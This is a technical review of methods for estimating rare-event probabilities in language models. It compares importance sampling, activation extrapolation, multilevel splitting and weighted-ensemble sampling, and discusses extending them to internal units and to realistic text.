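Wu and Hilton began this line of work on language models by estimating how often a particular token is a model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters and tokens from Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. To measure the true rates, they ran the models on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, then picked target tokens with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, random sampling finds an event with a rate of 10^-5 about half the time and one with a rate of 10^-9 almost never.

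They tested two versions of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to score how much each token tends to raise the target's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, and then sets

q(token) ∝ p(token) · e^(score/T)

Lowering T makes q favor high-scoring tokens more strongly. The weights are easy to compute because q, like p, is a product over positions. For the same reason, q can't favor a combination of tokens without also favoring each of them separately.

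Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(logit(x)/T)

Sampling directly from this distribution is hard, so the program takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it proposes changing one token, using the gradient as in greedy coordinate search. It accepts or rejects the change at random, with probabilities chosen so that in the long run it visits each input in proportion to q(x). This q can favor combinations of tokens, but successive inputs are nearly identical, and a short walk may never move far from the first trigger it finds.

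The alternative is to extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the event. In the simplest version, the researcher records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input and fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap is at least five standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about 3 × 10^-7.

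Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of the information in the activations. It transforms them to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then splits each one into a part along a direction that favors the target and a remainder. Any part can be combined with any remainder, so 65,536 real activations give about 4.3 billion (65,536²) artificial ones. QLD's estimate is the share of these that produce the target. The method assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

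Extrapolation is attractive when triggers are too hard to find. Nobody could find text that passes the hash-based check described earlier, but someone who understood the network could still estimate that a random input passes with probability about 2^-256.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the two kinds of importance sampling, ITGIS and MHIS, did best, followed by QLD, the normal distribution, and random sampling. ITGIS tended to do better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, whose ideas inspired the extrapolation approach. A reply in the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls the comparison a negative result for the center, but adds that such early experiments are not conclusive.

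### Multilevel splitting and estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that QLD outperformed importance sampling. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the event, so it estimates a rate of zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's error measure infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, fitted to the known true rates, where a positive b turns a zero into a small positive rate. Because the true rates needed to fit the formula are known only in a test, Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had worsened its results.

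They added a method of their own based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the target wins when s reaches 0. For rising levels L₁, L₂, … that end at 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets a level that about 40% of them reach. It discards the others, copies those that reached the level until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy by small random steps that keep it above the level. It then repeats this with a higher level. Since 0.4^15 is about 10^-6, an event with that probability takes about 15 levels. The steps follow a smooth distribution that approximates ordinary activations, so the method doesn't need to search through text.

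Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a family of losses that remain finite for estimates of zero. In one version, an error by a factor of 100 in either direction gives a loss of about 16. In another, an underestimate by a factor of 100 gives a loss of about 94, but an equally large overestimate gives only 3.6. The table shows the average losses over the eight distributions.

| Method | Equal penalties: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Higher penalty for underestimates: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
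|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Estimates of zero probably explain most of the losses for importance sampling. For an event with a true rate of 10^-7, the loss formula gives an estimate of zero a loss of about 330 with equal penalties and about 300,000 with the higher penalty for underestimates.

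When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting was best for two of the models and about level with QLD for the third, the two-layer model. That near tie comes from the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, the two-layer model's averages would be 19 for splitting and 52 for QLD. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD was best throughout because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a dangerous behavior is rare enough to ignore might prefer QLD's errors, whereas someone ranking many behaviors by frequency would care about errors in both directions.

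The best method also depends on how rare the event is. For targets that appeared 5 to 19 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, splitting had a loss of about 18 in every model, compared with 95 to 139 for QLD. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, a rate of about 5 × 10^-7 or more, QLD did better in the two-layer and four-layer models. The reference rates for the rarest targets are uncertain, since an event with a rate of 10^-9 is expected to appear only about four times in the reference runs.

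Repeating a splitting run would not reveal most of its error. Five runs on the same target typically agreed to within about 25%, but the error varied from one target to another by a factor of 5 in the best setting and over 1,000 in the worst. The main cause seems to be the smooth distribution used to approximate real activations. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution led to underestimates by a factor of 1,000 or more for 11 targets, while the heavy-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose did so for only one. Splitting can also count activations that no text produces. It took about seven minutes per target, compared with one or two minutes for importance sampling and about a second for QLD.

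### From output tokens to units

All these tests used a single output token as the target, models with at most four layers, and inputs with independent tokens. The first restriction is the easiest to remove. Importance sampling works for any event that the program can check after running the model, including f(x) > t. For a neuron or direction, MHIS would use

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(f(x)/T)

For a sparse-autoencoder latent, the exponent would use the pre-activation, as in optimization, and the activation would determine which texts count as hits. Multilevel splitting would also use the pre-activation as its score, with levels rising from ordinary values to the threshold.

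QLD would help much less. Its artificial activations are useful because whether a token is the model's top output depends on both of the pieces that QLD recombines. If the unit is a direction at the layer being studied, the natural choice is to split the activations along that direction, but then the remainder has no effect on whether the unit fires. The 4.3 billion combinations would contain only the 65,536 values of the unit's activation that the researcher already had. If none of those exceeded the threshold, the estimate would be zero. Splitting at the same layer would mostly reproduce the tail of the distribution the researcher had assumed. Both methods should be more useful at an earlier layer, where the unit's activation is a complicated function of the numbers they vary.

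No published study appears to have used importance sampling or splitting to estimate how often an internal unit fires. The closest work may be *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which approximates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer in networks with random weights, without running them on any samples. The method's advantage over random sampling in estimating the probability of extreme outputs grew as those outputs became rarer. Estimating how often an internal neuron fires is a similar problem, because the neuron's activation is an output of the layers before it. But the study used random weights and normally distributed random inputs, which don't resemble a trained model reading text.

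### Text with dependent tokens

Treating tokens as independent can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" each make up one token in 100,000. If they were independent, the full name would start at one position in 10^15. But if a tenth of the occurrences of "Golden" are followed by "Gate Bridge", the name starts at one position in a million. A researcher who multiplied the individual frequencies would conclude that a unit for the bridge almost never fires.

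The weights therefore require the probability of the whole text. Corpus counts can't provide it, since most passages never recur, but a generative language model can, because it gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · p(x₃ given x₁, x₂) · …

One model can both generate the samples and compute their probabilities, and it need not be the model that contains the unit. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model in this way for more realistic inputs.

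In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, as p(x). They estimated how often its 100-token continuations of one opening would have extreme scores on a readability formula. As in MHIS, they used a random walk that exponentially favored high or low scores, but each step cut the story at a random point and had the model write a new ending. The walk generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary continuations, but reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those continuations did. Some of the lowest estimates still changed substantially when the walk was twice as long, so they may be right only to the nearest order of magnitude. The method works for any number that can be computed from the text, including a unit's activation.

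*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while the model is writing. Suppose 100 unfinished texts each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to lead to the rare event. The program might replace those two with 50 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keep 50 of the other 98, raising the weight of each to 0.0196. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average even if the guess about which texts were promising was bad.

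A bad guess makes the estimate less precise. In a test estimating how often a classifier scored stories as highly toxic, the reference rate was about 1.24 × 10^-5. Grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished text needed more samples than random sampling for the same precision, because early sentences rarely show how a story will end. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first, and by toxicity later, needed about half as many samples as random sampling. The average estimate was 1.29 × 10^-5, close to the reference rate, but that rate is itself uncertain by more than a quarter because it comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the rate itself. The saving in samples might be even smaller for a unit that activates only when several conditions are met together, since unfinished text may give no sign that they will be.

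This method can use the same samples for several thresholds. In another test, the team lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after sampling. The weighted ensemble's estimates of the new rate were off by 1% to 14%. Two methods trained to target scores above 5 underestimated it by about 60%. One was an adaptation of *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which repeatedly copies the unfinished texts with the highest importance weights. A q designed for one threshold would cause the same problem for a researcher measuring how a unit's firing rate falls as the threshold rises.

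If the researcher has a guess about the trigger, the simplest distribution q to sample from is probably the same language model with an instruction to write about it. The weight of a text is its probability without the instruction divided by its probability with it. The weights vary more in longer texts because each is a product of per-token ratios. If the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3 over 100 independent tokens, so a weight two standard deviations above the median is about 400 times the median. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces this problem by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. The paper's q came from adding a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, and its method matched random sampling with 10 to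 20 times fewer samples. Adding a unit's own direction might not work as well, because the text that a unit promotes can differ from the text that activates it.

All these estimates describe text that a language model would write, which may differ most from human writing when the text is rare. Among the stories with extreme readability scores, Dorman and colleagues found some that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave them a high probability, though no person would write them. For a unit that responds to repetition, the estimate could therefore be far too high. One can check this by choosing a lower threshold that the unit exceeds several hundred times in a real corpus, then comparing the estimated rate at that threshold with the rate in the corpus. Agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement at the higher threshold, but a large difference would be reason to distrust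 the estimate.

When the suspected trigger is a phrase, a researcher can use an index to sample passages containing it from a corpus, without using the generative model. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion passages and the index finds the phrase in 10,000 of them. The researcher runs the model on a random 1,000 of these, and the unit fires on 600. The phrase therefore accounts for about 6,000 firing passages, or 6 × 10^-7 of the corpus. To look for other triggers, the researcher also runs the model on a million random passages without the phrase. If the unit fires on none of them, other triggers could still account for up to 3 × 10^-6 of passages, five times as many as the phrase. The index lets the researcher measure the known trigger's rate with few model runs, but reducing the uncertainty about unknown triggers still takes a larger random sample.
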